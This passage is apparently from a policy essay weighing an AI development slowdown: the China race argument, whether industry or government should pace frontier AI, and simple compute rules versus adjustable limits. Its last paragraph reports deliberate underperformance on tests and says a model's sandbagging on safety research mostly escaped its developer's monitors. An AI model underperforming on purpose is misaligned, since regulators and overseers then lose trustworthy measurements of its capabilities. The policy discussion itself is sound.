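The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not slow down too. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks that if American companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up because it would have fewer new models and ideas to copy. A year of safety research would cut the 6-point risk by about 1.3 points, more than four times as much as the alignment programme does. This assumes that the United States notices in time that its lead is nearly gone and is willing to speed up again.

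If China can steal American models, racing ahead gives both countries the same systems at almost the same time. Slowing down could plausibly leave the United States with a larger lead later, but only if American companies improve their security during the delay.

Another worry is that the wrong people would hold these powers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his own company was ahead of its competitors. Governments can abuse the same powers. The June order that made Anthropic switch off two models showed how quickly officials can act on evidence that the company disputes. A government that judged each company's safety case could also favor its friends over its critics.

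In reply, the AI Futures Project prefers rules that leave little room for judgement. A rule setting a minimum share of computing power applies equally to every frontier company, and auditors can count chips more easily than they can assess an argument. Amodei would let officials block individual models but would require them to follow a defined procedure. Lifland supports that power despite its problems, because he trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

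Simple rules, however, may not match the risks well. A rule that fixes a share of computing power gains most of its time early, when AI is less capable. Extra time is more useful later, when the risks are higher and AI can do more of the safety research. A limit on the size of training runs doesn't restrict improvements that come from models thinking for longer. Regulators could adjust the limits as they measure new models, but then companies would lobby over every adjustment and might train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors could detect this deliberate underperformance. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it when GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research, so regulators would need better methods before they relied on such measurements.
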